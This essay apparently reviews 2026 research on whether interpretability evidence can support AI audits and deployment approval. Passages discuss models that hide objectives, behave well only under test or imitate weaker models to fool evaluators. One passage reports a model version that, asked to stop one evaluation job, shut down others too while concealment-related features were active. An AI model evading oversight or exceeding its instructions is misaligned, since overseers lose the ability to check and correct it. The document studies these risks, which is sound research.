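Lan and colleagues think auditors can't yet rely on mechanistic findings because there is no agreed way to check them. Their main example is a set of small networks that learned group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how the networks did this. A third later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the two accounts impossible to compare. Since specialists can disagree even about a tiny network with an exactly defined task, publication alone gives a hospital or bank little assurance that a finding is correct.

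Researchers often share corrections only in forum comments, chat servers and private messages. In one comment, for instance, a researcher reported that a stricter test of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 recovered only a fraction of the effect. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for such results, which researchers would use to write guidelines for auditors. The platform would also track which claims depend on which assumptions, so that if an assumption failed, all the claims that depend on it would come into doubt.

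They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study reports that patching has identified the components responsible. The auditors hold the model version and data constant, check that the altered descriptions are realistic, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. These checks all succeed, but the auditors then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent".

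Some made-up figures show why this matters.

| Answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 20% | 30% |
| Not urgent | 40% | 60% |
| Anything else | 40% | 10% |

The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "not urgent" is still twice as likely. The *logit difference*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, is unchanged at ln(20/40) = ln(30/60) = −0.69. In the invented audit, several supposedly important components have little or no effect on this measure, or even a negative one, and the auditors reject the study's main claim. Rerunning the experiment unchanged would have appeared to confirm that claim.

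Perhaps the most serious objection is that the field changes too quickly for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as patching will last, and that people can keep revising the guidelines. Continual revision works for researchers, but a regulator can't hold a bank to a document that changes every month, so it would have to name a dated version. The platform also needs many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't have them yet.

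Another objection is that a technique needs no certificate if it works in practice. They have a good answer, which is that somebody still has to define what counts as working.

### Judging a finding by the decisions it changes

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability work as *actionable* if it leads people to make decisions, for some purpose outside interpretability research, that they wouldn't otherwise have made. How actionable the work is depends on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps.

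"These ten units may be relevant to fairness" is vague and untested, while "Switch off these ten units" is precise but still untested. To test it, the bank would have to show that switching off the units narrows the gap between districts without making the network worse at predicting repayment. It should also compare the result with the obvious alternative of removing the postcode from the application data and retraining.

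Orgad and colleagues insist on such comparisons because interpretability researchers have often compared their methods only with one another. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. But in robot learning, researchers traced which demonstrations had harmed performance and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

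The proposed test of a method's value to regulators is whether it makes more kinds of intervention feasible, at a lower cost than blunt steps like pausing deployment, and in a form that non-experts can follow. Orgad and colleagues write that the EU AI Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, which overstates the current requirement because Article 86, which they cite, covers only certain decisions.

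Some researchers, notably David Bau, defend curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree, and say they want an additional way to judge research rather than a rule for every paper. An auditor might worry more that an action can work for the wrong reason. For example, switching off the ten units could narrow the gap between districts only because it damages the network. Two of the paper's other criteria address this worry. Changing the identified components should have the predicted effect, and it should leave unrelated abilities intact.

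### Should internal evidence decide whether a system may be used?

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that internal evidence is relevant to deployment, but they consider it a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition.

They argue first that permission should cover a particular use, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution. An explanation of how the model works doesn't establish which of these uses is acceptable.

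Their second argument is that societies have long authorised experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon doesn't have to supply a theory of their own cognition. They pass exams, practise under supervision, face malpractice claims, and can lose their licence. Konrad and colleagues want six similar conditions for AI:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that somebody can check
- monitoring after release
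- a named responsible party
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing the system

Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of these. A bank that met five of the six conditions would average 83% but still score 0 and not get permission. It could understand every unit in its network and still fail because it didn't monitor refusals. In a rough assessment of existing rules against these conditions, American credit law does well on reasons and accountability but poorly on monitoring. Medicine has a similar gap. Of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

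The most serious objection to this position is that a model might behave well only while people are testing it, in which case looking inside may be the only way to find out. Surgeons can also behave better under supervision, but human minds are more familiar to us. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals plausibly gives the most direct signal of hidden objectives, but reply that understanding a problem doesn't mean being able to control it. They cite a 53-point gap between what a model represented internally and what it did.

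The 53-point figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tested whether a Qwen model detected medical hazards. A linear probe on the model's activations scored 98.2% on a measure called AUROC, meaning it ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The model's own answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The figure seems to be the difference between these two percentages, which measure different things, though the gap is clearly large.

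Correcting the model proved difficult. Researchers found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards, but steering the model with them changed no answers. The best method fixed 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, which raised the number of correct detections from 65 to 80 out of 144.

This is good evidence against relying on internal methods for repairs, but it doesn't answer the objection. An auditor who detects a hidden objective can refuse to approve the model rather than repair it. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, yet none of their six conditions requires it. Their scheme fits a lending network, whose outputs people can check, better than an advanced agent that might recognise a test.

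### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One convincing demonstration is enough to show that the lending network uses postcodes, but an engineer trying to show that it doesn't would have to rule out every group of units, including groups that act only in combination, and every kind of application.

Ordinary testing can put an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen applications and none shows the behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar applications, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A bank with a million applicants could still treat nearly 1,000 of them that way. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same during the test as it does in normal use.

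Without that assumption, behaviour is much weaker evidence. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can answer as though those were the only distinctions it drew. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, no behavioural test can detect the imitation. The proof is idealised, because a real model would have to work out what its evaluator can notice and imitate the weaker model without making a mistake.

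Looking inside the model doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose a probe records only whether a unit is active. The unit's activation is 2 for applicants from the old harbour and 10 for those from a new estate next to it, and the network penalises only those from the estate. The probe reads "active" for both groups, as it would if the network treated them alike, so its readings can't establish equal treatment. Mahran makes the general point that a probe merging two internal states can't prove that a model doesn't distinguish them.

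A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses techniques from neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs, which most methods lack. Each guarantee still covers only the range and property that someone specified. Orgad and colleagues call verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

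Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless want internal evidence in safety reviews, because a model that hides an objective can leave the same behavioural record as one that has none. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of evidence:

1. A linear probe detects when a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Patching identifies components whose removal weakens the behaviour by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
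3. A comparison shows that the relevant structure emerged during safety training.

An outside verifier would repeat the work on a fixed computing budget, in a sealed environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the replication failed. This procedure covers most of what an auditor needs. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching for models above 405 billion.

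However, the pilot accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", for example that it refuses to help make biological weapons. Such claims assert that a behaviour is present, so a developer could pass without showing that the model has no hidden objective. The 0.95 threshold comes from the experiments on deception, and refusals might need a different one. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a developer could train a model to pass the probe, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

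### What a developer has done with it

Anthropic has published some detailed examples. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a section on the model's internals that includes large-scale monitoring of activations in records of its training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, lists sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

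These tools revealed something that the model's text didn't. According to *Section 4a*, another part of that summary, features related to rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model did things it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. The actions were visible without the tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an earlier version, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down others as well. The internal evidence mainly helped in judging whether this was a simple error. One feature was labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", but the label doesn't establish that the model felt anything.

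Internal evidence carried modest weight in the accompanying risk report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report relied on several sources, including behavioural audits, monitoring of training data, trial use inside the company and tests of whether the model could act covertly. For its previous models, Anthropic's main argument was that they couldn't have hidden coherent bad goals through months of heavy use. The company wrote that it was "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it had done.

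Later documents fit this pattern. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported internal signs that the model recognised reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. In September, with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because of what models had done in incidents it had disclosed, not because of evidence from inside a model.

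Outsiders can't easily check these findings. Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the passages it had removed from the public risk report, but reading a fuller report wouldn't let them repeat an experiment on the activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were. It didn't evaluate the models.

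### Does any standard accept such evidence?

No standard in force or in public draft seems to set a test for mechanistic evidence. Neither ISO/IEC 12792 nor TS 6254 gives an auditor a threshold for deciding that a circuit is real, and the requirements on interpretation tools in the draft European standard on human oversight aren't public. Lan and colleagues call for guidelines, and Seth and Sankarapu invent their own thresholds, which suggests that no existing standard supplies either.

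Laws don't exclude internal evidence. Lan and colleagues note that laws set goals for transparency without prescribing methods, as Article 13 of the AI Act does. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. In the seven they treat as their main cases, the accepted evidence is generally behavioural tests, alone or with documents. They argue that some of these texts implicitly demand more than such evidence can prove. Their argument depends heavily on how the texts are interpreted, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original texts.

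American credit supervisors come closer to requiring a test. Lan and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examiners were looking for less discriminatory alternatives to lenders' models, and expected lenders to validate how they chose the reasons they gave for refusing credit. A lender could use patching as part of that validation.

General auditing standards are the most open to evidence from inside a model. Yoo notes that they call for conclusions based on sufficient and appropriate evidence, whatever its kind. "Sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. The ten-unit experiment could support a conclusion that the lending network penalises certain postcodes. Rerunning a few hundred applications with different postcodes could support the same conclusion, and it is cheaper, covers more applicants,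 and is easier for another auditor to repeat.
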